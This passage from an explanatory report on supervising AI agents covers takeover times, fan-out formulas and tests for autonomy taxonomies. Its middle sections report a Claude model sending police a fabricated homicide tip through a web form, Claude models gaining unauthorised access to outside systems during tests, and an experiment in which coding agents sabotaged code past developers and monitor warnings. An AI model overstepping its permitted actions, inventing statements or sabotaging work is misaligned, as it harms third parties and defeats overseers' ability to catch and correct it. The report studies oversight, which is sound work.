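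In their mathematical model, staff review work with an automated checker, and the organisation pays for practice to maintain their skills. A better checker finds more errors by itself, so extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, and the organisation has less reason to pay for practice.

| In the model's illustration | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
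|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of real staff. They show that a sensible attempt to reduce average costs can cause a large loss of backup skill.

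Retraining people after a failure takes time. If staff lose 10 per cent of their ability each month and new training takes four months to take effect, an organisation has to start with 1.372 times the ability it needs (1/0.9³). A retailer that must always be able to decide 100 refunds a day by hand would need to start with enough skilled staff to decide about 137.

Some regulators therefore require recent practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short needs 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Some evidence for such rules comes from a study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual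 approach better than total flying experience did.

A taxonomy could attach a similar condition to any level that relies on a human taking over. The retailer might have its clerk decide ten cases a day before seeing the agent's answers, which would take her half an hour. If the retailer won't pay for that time, it should plan to pause refunds when the agent fails, because it can't count on her to take over.

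### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires overseers to be able to do the system's work themselves.

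These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decided which customers could buy on credit probably would.

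Article 14 makes oversight measures depend partly on a system's autonomy, but the Act has no numbered levels and does not tie the overseer's competence to autonomy. The Act therefore allows different knowledge requirements for someone who confirms the statement of a formal proof and someone who reviews a legal memo. But Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how organisations should maintain overseers' competence once AI does the routine work. A lender could train its credit officers before introducing a system, have them approve its decisions for two years, and then have no evidence that any of them could still judge a difficult application.

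## How fast must a supervisor respond, and how many agents can one person oversee?

A supervisor who knows the task well can still be too late to prevent harm. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and then do it, all within the time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

An organisation can meet this condition by speeding up any of the four steps or by lengthening the budget. The retailer's payment settings lengthen the budget.

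### One refund agent, several deadlines

When the payment system pays refunds immediately, the time budget for a single wrong refund is practically zero, but the clerk can still limit the damage from a series. Suppose a fraudster finds a type of receipt that the agent always accepts and uses it to collect $50 every five minutes. If the retailer is willing to lose $300, the clerk has 30 minutes from the first payment to stop the agent. If she needs five minutes to understand the pattern, two to decide what to do and one to act, she has 22 minutes to notice it. She therefore has to check the payments about every 20 minutes for as long as the agent runs.

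A one-day hold lets the clerk check the queue once a day, but she has to read the oldest cases first. Suppose the agent approves 100 refunds spread evenly over 24 hours, and the clerk opens the queue at nine each morning and takes five hours to read it. If she starts with the oldest case, she reaches every refund before the system pays it, but if she starts with the newest, the system pays 17 of the 100 before she gets to them. Weekends are a bigger problem, because the system pays Friday evening's refunds on Saturday evening, before a clerk who works Monday to Friday can see them.

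The clerk's deadline also depends on whether a refund can be reversed. If the retailer pays refunds immediately as store credit, it can cancel the credit until the customer spends it. The clerk then has perhaps ten minutes to catch a fraudster and several weeks to catch an honest customer's overpayment, so she should check large credits to new accounts first. With a bank transfer, she would have no time to catch either. Both payment methods count as level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and as high autonomy in the OECD's grades, so the retailer can't use either rating to work out how soon she has to look.

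### How long do people need to take over?

Researchers have measured takeover most thoroughly in driving, because a level 3 car has to ask its driver for help early enough for the driver to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, doing something that needed their eyes, receiving only a visual warning, or taking over for the first time in the experiment. They also took longer in less urgent situations, so a slow response doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have responded faster.

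Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control. A carmaker that planned for the average driver would therefore give some people far too little time.

Drivers can also take control of the car before they are able to control it well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

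Remote operators have similar difficulties. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2024), gamers and ship's navigators supervised one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical situation. They did worse with three ships, with less time and without decision-support software. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only a minor effect on their performance, and neither group did better overall. Because no session lasted longer than 30 minutes, the study doesn't establish that boredom is harmless over an eight-hour shift.

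In their 2026 review of testing for military command systems, Richard and colleagues conclude that the time available to intervene is consistently among the strongest predictors of successful takeover in remote supervision, and often matters more than experience alone. The review does not independently confirm the ship experiment, which is one of the three studies it cites for this conclusion. It also did not assess how to test supervision of military agents. Still, its conclusion implies that an organisation may gain less from hiring more experienced supervisors than from giving its existing ones more time to intervene.

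The surroundings also affect how hard it is to respond. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to watch a simulated self-driving car or drone and report hazards. Other vehicles could approach the car from eight positions on the ground, and other drones could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights. These hazards started about 50 metres away and approached at 15 metres a second, so a hovering drone had little more than three seconds before a collision. Participants had the same monitoring role in both cases but reported less situation awareness and a higher workload with the drone.

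In one study, a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were improved participants' awareness ratings without adding to their workload. The ratings came from a questionnaire, which may partly measure confidence, and participants only had to report hazards, not avoid them. The paper also cites research in which vibrating seats helped drivers take over faster, though they could also make steering less stable.

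### What carries over to agents that work for hours?

Takeover times measured in driving experiments don't carry over to office agents. In those experiments, timing usually starts when an alarm sounds, so the participant spends almost no time noticing the problem, and she has to understand only the current traffic. A person called to help an office agent that has been running for three hours may have to read what it has done so far, which could take ten minutes or an hour. She can safely take that long if the agent has stopped to wait for her, but if it is still sending payments, she should probably stop it before she starts reading.

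Some of the patterns probably carry over. A clerk who is on the phone when a warning appears will respond later, and she will need more time if she oversees several agents. She may also press the right button before she understands the problem, just as drivers take the wheel before they can steer steadily. Restarting the refund agent takes seconds, but she shouldn't do it until she knows why it was paying the wrong people.

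*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* (2025) raises the problem of drifting attention for ships too. The supervisor of a slow-moving ship may have minutes instead of seconds to respond, but the extra time helps only if she realises that she needs to respond.

Office software can also act much faster than a car. An agent with access to a bulk payment tool could send a thousand refunds in a few seconds, before any clerk could stop it. The retailer would need the kind of automatic response Bainbridge recommended, such as a limit on total payments.

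### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Noticing the problem took far longer than any other step in a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In this case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder.

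The model filled in the page's tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the killer's description, although the site gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to understand the incident, decide what to do and tell the police. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

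The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. No supervisor had prevented the harm. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so Anthropic could not have counted on that happening again. A one-day hold on outgoing forms would not have helped by itself, because it would have expired 71 days before anybody looked.

A second case shows why noticing can take so long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The fourth happened in January, but it was in some transcripts that the search missed. Anthropic found those only in August, while assembling records for METR, an organisation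 that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them at one minute each, so the company had Claude review them. The second search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

These were tests, and a business that assigns a clerk to one agent should notice problems sooner. But the clerk would also notice them late if the retailer kept complete records and never gave her time to read them. Bot Mutiny reports that after the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This prevents the actions, so nobody has to respond to them quickly, but it also means the evaluations don't test how models behave on the live internet.

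### How many agents can one person handle?

A supervisor with several agents must divide her time among them, so the time condition also limits how many she can oversee. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) and *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) relate fan-out to neglect time (N), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (I), which is how long a person needs to get the robot ready to work alone again.

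While one agent works unattended for N minutes, its supervisor can attend to N / I others, at I minutes each. Adding the first agent gives:

Fan-out = N / I + 1

If each agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of a supervisor's attention, her fan-out, the number of agents she can handle, is 30 / 6 + 1 = 6. She spends six minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first after 36 minutes, just as its 30 minutes alone run out. If each interaction takes 12 minutes, fan-out falls to 30 / 12 + 1 = 3.5, so she can fully handle only three agents. Agents whose work is harder to understand can therefore halve the number she can supervise, even if they need attention no more often.

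This calculation has her working without a break, and the agents needing her one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that unmanned aircraft spend waiting for their operator. An aircraft may wait while the operator works out what it is doing, while she deals with another aircraft, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Adding a waiting time (W) to each interaction gives:

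Fan-out = N / (I + W) + 1

Four minutes of waiting would reduce the number of agents the supervisor can oversee from six to 30 / (6 + 4) + 1 = 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting reduced the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the aircraft were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent. Delay in noticing problems, which had such serious consequences in the Philadelphia case, therefore also limits how many systems one person can run.

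### When several agents need help at once

An average waiting time can hide the worst moments. Each of the six agents needs attention for 6 minutes out of every 36, or a sixth of the time. If they need attention at random moments instead of in turn, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time, even before a queue builds up.

Agents are harder to supervise when they can all fail for the same reason. If all six rely on the same warehouse database and it stops working, they may all call the supervisor in the same minute. Helping all six would take her 36 minutes, so she could help only three within the 20-minute time budget. The retailer could give her fewer agents, or make all six stop making payments when the database fails, which would give her time to help them one by one.

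Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical military system that keeps reassigning tasks as units' status changes. The system's output, not the number of staff, determines how many items each officer must monitor, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. A commander who set staffing levels in a quiet week would have too few officers in a crisis.

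### Neglect time when errors are silent

A supervisor can see that a robot stuck against a wall needs help because it stops making progress. The refund agent, however, can approve a forged receipt and carry on as normal. If the retailer measures neglect time only by the agent's requests for help, an agent that never asks will appear to need no supervision.

The retailer should instead ask how long the agent can run before the errors it hasn't reported become unacceptable. If the agent makes 100 decisions in an eight-hour day and gets four wrong, it makes one error every two hours on average. If the retailer wants the clerk to catch up before the agent is likely to make a second error, neglect time is about two hours. In that time the agent decides 25 cases, which take the clerk 75 minutes to read.

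The refund agent also keeps working while she reads, unlike a robot that waits for its operator. The "+ 1" in the formula applies only when an agent pauses during the interaction, so fan-out here is N / I. The table compares three ways to supervise. The first assumes that the agent asks one question every two hours and that an answer takes five minutes.

| What the clerk does every two hours | Her time per agent | Fan-out | Unreported errors she can catch |
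|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the agent's question | 5 minutes | 24 | None |
| Reads a random tenth of the cases | 7.5 minutes on average | 16 | About one in ten |
| Reads every case | 75 minutes | 1.6 | All, if she recognises them |

The same clerk could therefore oversee 24 agents or only one, depending on which errors the retailer expects her to find. If she reads everything, leaving the agents alone for longer wouldn't let her oversee more of them, because four hours of work takes twice as long to read as two. A tool that checks outputs would help, since it would shorten each interaction without reducing the share of errors caught.

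### Running several coding agents

Programmers already supervise several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly did so. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and three was the most common number. One delegated small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers often started a second agent to avoid sitting idle while the first one worked, and they tried to choose tasks that wouldn't affect the same files.

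All 14 supervisors found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, yet supervisors missed these most consistently. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance, but they could still miss an update if they looked away briefly. A missed question usually delays the work because the agent waits for an answer, while a missed error can do more harm because the next agent may build on it.

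Developers with three agents are unlikely to be reading all the code. Long and colleagues cite estimates that AI agents average 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, code written in ten minutes would take 35 to 100 minutes to read. If the agent waits for its developer to finish reading, fan-out (the number of agents one person can oversee) is between 1.1 and 1.3, so one agent would take up most of her time. Real agents also spend time planning and running tests, which would raise fan-out, but probably not enough to explain 20 sessions.

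The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to make this supervision easier. It identifies tasks that depend on one another or change the same files, and suggests an order for them. It also logs each agent's work, and a dashboard marks agents that have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on one software project with the tool and another without it, with the order balanced across developers. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

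| Average per developer | Usual tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and 14 of the 16 developers preferred the tool to their current set-up. They also reported that they spent less effort tracking the agents and switched between them less. This fits the idea that waiting time limits fan-out, since a developer who sees a blinking request can answer it sooner.

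But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review or merge the code, which removed much of the interaction time that real supervision needs. The experiment shows that a better display helps people keep more agents busy for 20 minutes, but not that they could catch the mistakes of three agents as well as those of two.

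People can see a warning and still fail to act on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that sabotaged their code, and 94 per cent failed to detect the sabotage. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code and reported that they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

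## How can a taxonomy be tested for its use in oversight?

An organisation can test whether a taxonomy helps people supervise by sorting real deployments into its categories and measuring what their supervisors have to do. A deployment is an agent together with its tools, settings and the people responsible for it. This test is needed because a taxonomy can be popular without helping anyone supervise. Similarly, developers liked ParallelPilot, but nobody measured whether it helped them catch more mistakes.

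| Test | Question | Procedure | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Do independent raters choose the same category? | Two raters sort the same written descriptions without conferring | Cohen's kappa | Below 0.6 |
| Separation | Do the categories differ in supervisory demand? | Researchers measure how much time supervisors need in each deployment | Eta squared | No higher than random sorting usually gives |
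| Failure | Do people handle errors better in some categories than in others? | Researchers plant errors and give every supervisor the same time | Shares of errors detected and repaired | Similar shares in every category |
| Time | Do supervisors respond soon enough? | Researchers time each response from the first sign of an error | Share of failures handled within the time budget | Some deployments in a category are nearly always in time and others usually late |
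| Skill | Does the category predict which supervisors succeed? | People of known skill supervise deployments from every category | Share of successes and failures predicted correctly | No better than making the same prediction for everyone |
| Added value | Does the label help anyone who already has a plain description? | Researchers predict demand, and managers plan staffing, with and without the label | Fall in prediction and staffing errors | No fall |

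Statisticians have long used kappa and eta squared, and human-factors researchers routinely plant errors and measure response times. This section proposes combining these measures into six tests, and also proposes which results count as failure. Several research teams have done something close to the sorting test on AI systems, but no published study appears to have run the other five on a taxonomy of AI agents.

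### Do raters agree on the category?

The raters should not have designed the taxonomy. They need a description of each agent that covers its tools and permissions, what happens to its output, and who supervises it. The agents they rate should include nearly identical pairs, such as the retailer's refund agent with and without the one-day payment hold, to show whether raters notice a setting that changes the supervisor's job.

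Raters will sometimes agree by luck, so Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters mark 100 items as pass or fail. Each passes 90, and their marks agree on 90 of the items. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If both raters passed everything, kappa would be undefined, and the items would give no evidence that either could recognise a failure.

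When a taxonomy puts nearly everything in one category, raters will often agree by chance. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorted 49 robots cleared by the American medical regulator. It put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, four at level 2 and three at level 3. It doesn't report how well independent raters agreed. Two raters who used the levels in those proportions would agree on about 75 per cent of robots by chance. They could agree on 44 of the 49 and still have a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.6. A fair sorting test therefore needs deployments from every category.

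Researchers can also raise kappa by giving partial credit for near misses. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 with no credit for near misses, 0.63 with some and 0.74 with more. One more exact agreement would have raised the highest figure to 0.87, so seven items are too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers testing a taxonomy for oversight should give no partial credit, because confusing adjacent levels can be dangerous. A driver who mistakes Level 2 of the driving scale for Level 3 may stop watching the road when she is the only one watching it.

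Cohen's kappa also requires the same two raters for every item. Most evaluations of agents don't meet this condition, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). Evaluations with more than two raters, or with raters who change between items, need a related measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

The closest existing test is the code inspection by Cihon and colleagues. Agreement between raters fell below 0.6 for two of the five attributes, and the raters did not combine the attributes into an overall level.

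In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) tested a scale closer to a supervisor's concerns. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels, from H1, where an agent handles a task alone, to H5, where it needs continuous human involvement to function. They asked 52 AI experts which level was feasible for each of 844 work tasks, with at least two experts per task. Although extra reviews kept the ratings for each task close together, agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.511, which would fail a pass mark of 0.6. But the experts were judging what AI could do in general, so some may have disagreed about the technology rather than the meaning of the levels. Experts might agree more when rating descriptions of particular deployments.

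People can apply autonomy levels consistently when the material is clear. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers sorted software developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94 on 67 sets of answers. Those answers stated each developer's limit, but a rater must infer an agent's level from its settings and its users' habits.

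Passing the sorting test is only a start. Two raters would agree perfectly if they sorted agents by the first letter of their names.

### Do the categories separate light work from heavy work?

Supervisory demand has no standard unit, so researchers have to choose one. A practical choice is the time a trained supervisor needs each day to catch 90 per cent of planted errors before they do harm. Researchers could allow 10 minutes a day, then 20, and so on, until supervisors reach that rate. This is similar to assisted evaluation, which measures the least help an agent needs.

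Eta squared is the share of the variation in demand that lies between categories:

η² = between-category sum of squares / total sum of squares

The total sum of squares adds up the squared differences between each deployment's demand and the overall average. The between-category sum does the same after replacing each deployment's demand with the average for its category. Eta squared is 0 if every category has the same average, and 1 if deployments within each category all need the same time.

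The 12 deployments below and all their figures are invented to show the calculation, so they are not evidence for or against any real taxonomy. Taxonomy A sorts deployments by the person's role, and taxonomy B sorts them by how someone can check the agent's work.

| Deployment (invented) | Supervisor's minutes a day | Taxonomy A | Taxonomy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | 10 | Approver | Software check |
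| File conversion | 20 | Consultant | Software check |
| Stock reordering | 30 | Consultant | Software check |
| Delivery scheduling | 60 | Observer | Software check |
| Address changes | 30 | Approver | Comparison with a record |
| Expense claims | 50 | Consultant | Comparison with a record |
| Insurance claims | 70 | Observer | Comparison with a record |
| Supplier payments | 90 | Observer | Comparison with a record |
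| Letters to customers | 60 | Observer | Expert judgement |
| Screening of job applicants | 80 | Approver | Expert judgement |
| Contract review | 100 | Consultant | Expert judgement |
| Legal research | 120 | Approver | Expert judgement |

The overall average is 60 minutes. In taxonomy A, the averages are 50 minutes for consultants, 60 for approvers and 70 for observers. Each category has four deployments, so the between-category sum of squares is:

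4 × (50 − 60)² + 4 × (60 − 60)² + 4 × (70 − 60)² = 800

| | Taxonomy A | Taxonomy B |
|---|---|---|
| Category averages, in minutes | 50, 60, 70 | 30, 60, 90 |
| Between-category sum of squares | 800 | 7,200 |
| Total sum of squares | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| Eta squared | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Taxonomy A accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in demand and taxonomy B for 57 per cent. A manager who allowed 60 minutes for every deployment would typically be wrong by about 32 minutes (the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight). Using the category averages from taxonomy A would reduce the error only to 31 minutes, because an approver might need 10 minutes or 120. Taxonomy B would reduce it to 21 minutes. That is a useful improvement, but the error is still large for a job that takes half an hour.

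Even a meaningless taxonomy will usually score above zero. Sorting these deployments at random into three groups of four would give an average eta squared of 2/11, or 0.18, which is higher than taxonomy A's score. Random sorting would match taxonomy B's score only about 2 per cent of the time, but this comparison is fair only if taxonomy B's designer had not seen the demand figures first. Extra categories also raise the score. Random sorting into six categories would average 0.45, and giving every deployment its own category would produce a perfect 1, though the manager would learn nothing new from it. Researchers should therefore compare each taxonomy with random sorting into the same number of categories.

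Eta squared doesn't show which category is harder, so researchers also have to look at the category averages. For example, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a related measure, a partial eta squared of 0.30, for what they called a large effect of automation on nuclear operators' situation awareness. Awareness rose, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it rose or fell.

### Do people catch more errors in some categories?

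Total time doesn't show what happens when something goes wrong, so researchers also need to plant errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its official level. It recommends giving reviewers proposals that look harmless but are materially wrong, and blocking those actions before they take effect. The retailer could add a forged receipt to the clerk's queue and have the payment system refuse the refund even if she approves it.

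The agent itself has to appear to make the mistake. According to Wickens and colleagues, in a proper test in the nuclear control room, the software would have failed, for example by suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical change. Researchers should also plant several kinds of failure. For the refund agent, these could include a forged receipt, a false warehouse record and an unannounced change in how the agent applies the holiday policy.

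Every planted error needs an undisputed answer. In *Inter-rater reliability of query/probe-based techniques for measuring situation awareness*, process experts who supplied answer keys for questions about a simulated nuclear plant agreed only moderately, although the questions seemed direct. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a receipt they have forged themselves rather than a refund that merely looks too generous.

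Researchers should count detection and recovery separately, since a clerk may recognise a bad refund but fail to stop it. They should also allot the same amount of supervisor time to every category. If the retailer assigns two clerks to each of the hardest deployments and one to each of the others, the extra clerk might make up for the difficulty and leave detection equal across categories.

A precedent from outside AI is *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which compared manual control with partial and full automation in a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Categories of automation can therefore affect attention, at least in one task designed to compare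 them.

### Do supervisors respond in time?

The same planted errors can show whether supervisors respond within the time budget. The share of errors handled in time is more informative than the average response time. Suppose a clerk has 20 minutes to stop each of ten planted frauds and takes 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 32, 38 and 42 minutes. Her average is 15 minutes, which is within the budget, but she is too late for three of the ten.

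Timing should start at the first sign of an error, not when an alert appears, so that it includes the time the supervisor takes to notice it. An error that nobody notices has no response time, but it should still count as late, because leaving it out would make inattentive supervisors look faster than they are.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a supervisor takes to acknowledge a handover separately from how long they take to gain competent control, and recording what the agent does during the delay. A clerk may acknowledge a warning within seconds but need ten minutes to work out which payments to stop.

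A taxonomy has a problem when one category contains both deployments that supervisors nearly always handle in time and deployments that they usually handle too late. A manager who knows only the category then can't tell whether to put a clerk on call. Some categories will have more demanding deadlines than others, but that isn't a fault in the taxonomy.

### Does the category predict who will succeed?

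For the skill test, researchers first assess how well each supervisor knows the task, knows the agent's usual failures and can take over from the agent. Before the supervisors start, the taxonomy's designers predict which of these skills each category requires, and at what level. The supervisors then work on deployments from every category, and researchers compare the supervisors' results with the predictions.

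The comparison needs a baseline. If 14 of 20 clerks succeed, someone who predicts success for all of them will be right 70 per cent of the time. A taxonomy whose predictions are also correct for 14 clerks is no more accurate than that blanket guess.

Most current taxonomies would need skill requirements added before anyone could run this test. Adding them would be worthwhile because skill can matter a great deal within one category, as it did among the programmers who supervised the same coding agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

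### Does the label add anything to a plain description?

A manager rarely has to plan from an autonomy label alone. She can also find out how serious an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how easy the work is to check and how much work there is. If those four facts already predict the demand on supervisors, she doesn't need the label for planning.

Researchers can test a taxonomy by predicting demand from the four facts, then adding the category and checking whether the predictions improve for deployments they have not used before. A common rule of thumb is ten cases for each quantity in the prediction. Four facts and a three-category label make six quantities (the label needs two), so the test would need about 60 deployments, and twelve would be far too few.

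Researchers can test whether the labels help managers plan supervision. All managers read the same descriptions and decide how many hours of supervision to provide, but a randomly chosen half of the managers also see the labels. Researchers then compare the planned hours with the measured demand. They should report shortages and surpluses separately, because too little supervision lets errors through, while too much only costs money. The labels could make planning worse if managers see "level 2" and don't read the rest of the description.

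*Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a single label for clinical robots can hide important differences in oversight. It recommends replacing the label with four descriptions, which cover what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without continuous input, and who approves risky actions and remains accountable. This is plausible, but four descriptions take longer to read and compare than one label. The staffing experiment could show whether managers plan better with the four descriptions.

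### What an experiment has to control

Researchers should vary only the interface controls that are part of each category, such as the off-switch that Feng and colleagues require for observers, and keep everything else the same, including the case records and alerts. If approvers see the original receipt and observers see only a log, researchers can't tell whether the role or the display caused a difference between them.

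Supervisors need training in both the task and the controls, and enough practice to reach a steady pace. Otherwise, the experiment may measure how quickly people learn an unfamiliar screen. Researchers should assign people to categories at random, or have everyone work in all the categories in different orders. They should wait until the end to reveal which errors people missed, because such feedback may have helped participants improve in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round.

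Planted errors must be rare, or people will expect them. When Wang and colleagues studied people monitoring cars and drones, each participant did 18 trials, and in each one the vehicle travelled for only about ten seconds before other vehicles closed in. This design works for comparing displays, but it doesn't test whether somebody stays alert through a quiet afternoon. If the retailer plants one error in every 100 refunds and its clerk reads 20 cases an hour, she will meet a planted error about once every five hours.

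Test sessions have to be long enough for attention to drift and habits to form. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that most experiments on people working with AI are short laboratory studies. Its own study followed people for three months in their everyday jobs. A realistic compromise would be to test supervisors over several full shifts in a laboratory, then plant a few errors each month in their normal work.

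The agent's model and error rate must also stay the same throughout. Researchers need to measure performance both in ordinary operation and during failures, and to calculate beforehand how many participants they need.

### Why intervention counts and workload ratings can mislead

Interventions are easy to count because the software already records them, but the count doesn't show whether the supervisor was right. Suppose two clerks each stop ten refunds in a day when the agent has made four mistakes. One clerk stops all four bad refunds and six good ones, while the other stops ten good refunds and misses every mistake.

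The number of refunds the clerk stops also depends on how good the agent is. If that number falls, she may be paying less attention or the agent may have improved. Approval times and rejection rates have the same weakness. They can support other evidence, but only cases with known answers show how many errors the clerk missed and how many sound decisions she blocked.

Workload ratings can't replace a measure of results, because a supervisor who has stopped checking may report a low workload. They are still worth collecting, since a high rating can show that a team is getting good results only by working unsustainably hard.

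When people rate their own awareness of a situation, their answers may reflect their confidence or workload as well as what they know. Wang and colleagues cite a study that compared a self-rating questionnaire with SAGAT, which stops the task to test what people know. SAGAT scores tracked the accuracy of people's knowledge, while the questionnaire scores were more closely related to their confidence. In another study they cite, licensed control-room operators' answers to two of the questionnaire's three parts correlated with their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort. Researchers who use such a questionnaire alongside the NASA-TLX, a workload scale, may therefore be measuring workload twice.

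### Will anyone ever have enough data?

Price made the most serious objection in 1985. Methods for dividing work between people and machines depended on large quantities of human performance data that designers could adjust to each new system, and he wrote that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." Jamieson and Skraaning quoted him more than 30 years later and thought he had been right. They could not imagine their field finding the resources to collect the data.

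Such a test takes many hours of supervision. Suppose supervisors catch 80 per cent of errors in one category and 60 per cent in another. Researchers need about 80 planted errors in each category to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If they plant one error every five hours, that takes 400 hours of supervision per category, or 1,200 hours for three categories. They would need more errors, and so more hours, if they used only a few supervisors, because one person's results tend to be similar.

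But Price was writing about predicting performance in systems not yet built. Comparing a taxonomy's categories on existing deployments is a smaller task. It is also easier to plant a false receipt in office software than a stuck valve in a power station, and the software can record the response automatically. Even nuclear researchers have found cheaper methods. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sponsored a project to obtain a low-cost simulator for measuring how people perform in control rooms.

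Price's objection remains strong for the separation and added-value tests, which need dozens of varied deployments. A single retailer won't have that many, so companies would have to pool their results or a regulator would have to collect them. Companies may be reluctant to share how often their supervisors miss errors.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar choice between checklists and experiments for the European Union's AI Act. A checklist can easily confirm that an overseer has had training and has a stop button, but not that she catches errors. Experiments can show whether she does, but they require time and specialist knowledge, and their results may not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer.

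Researchers can also run the six tests in order of effort, starting with the least. Two raters can sort 50 written descriptions in a few days. If they can't agree on the categories, researchers can skip the 1,200 hours of measuring what those categories predict.

### Will the results last?

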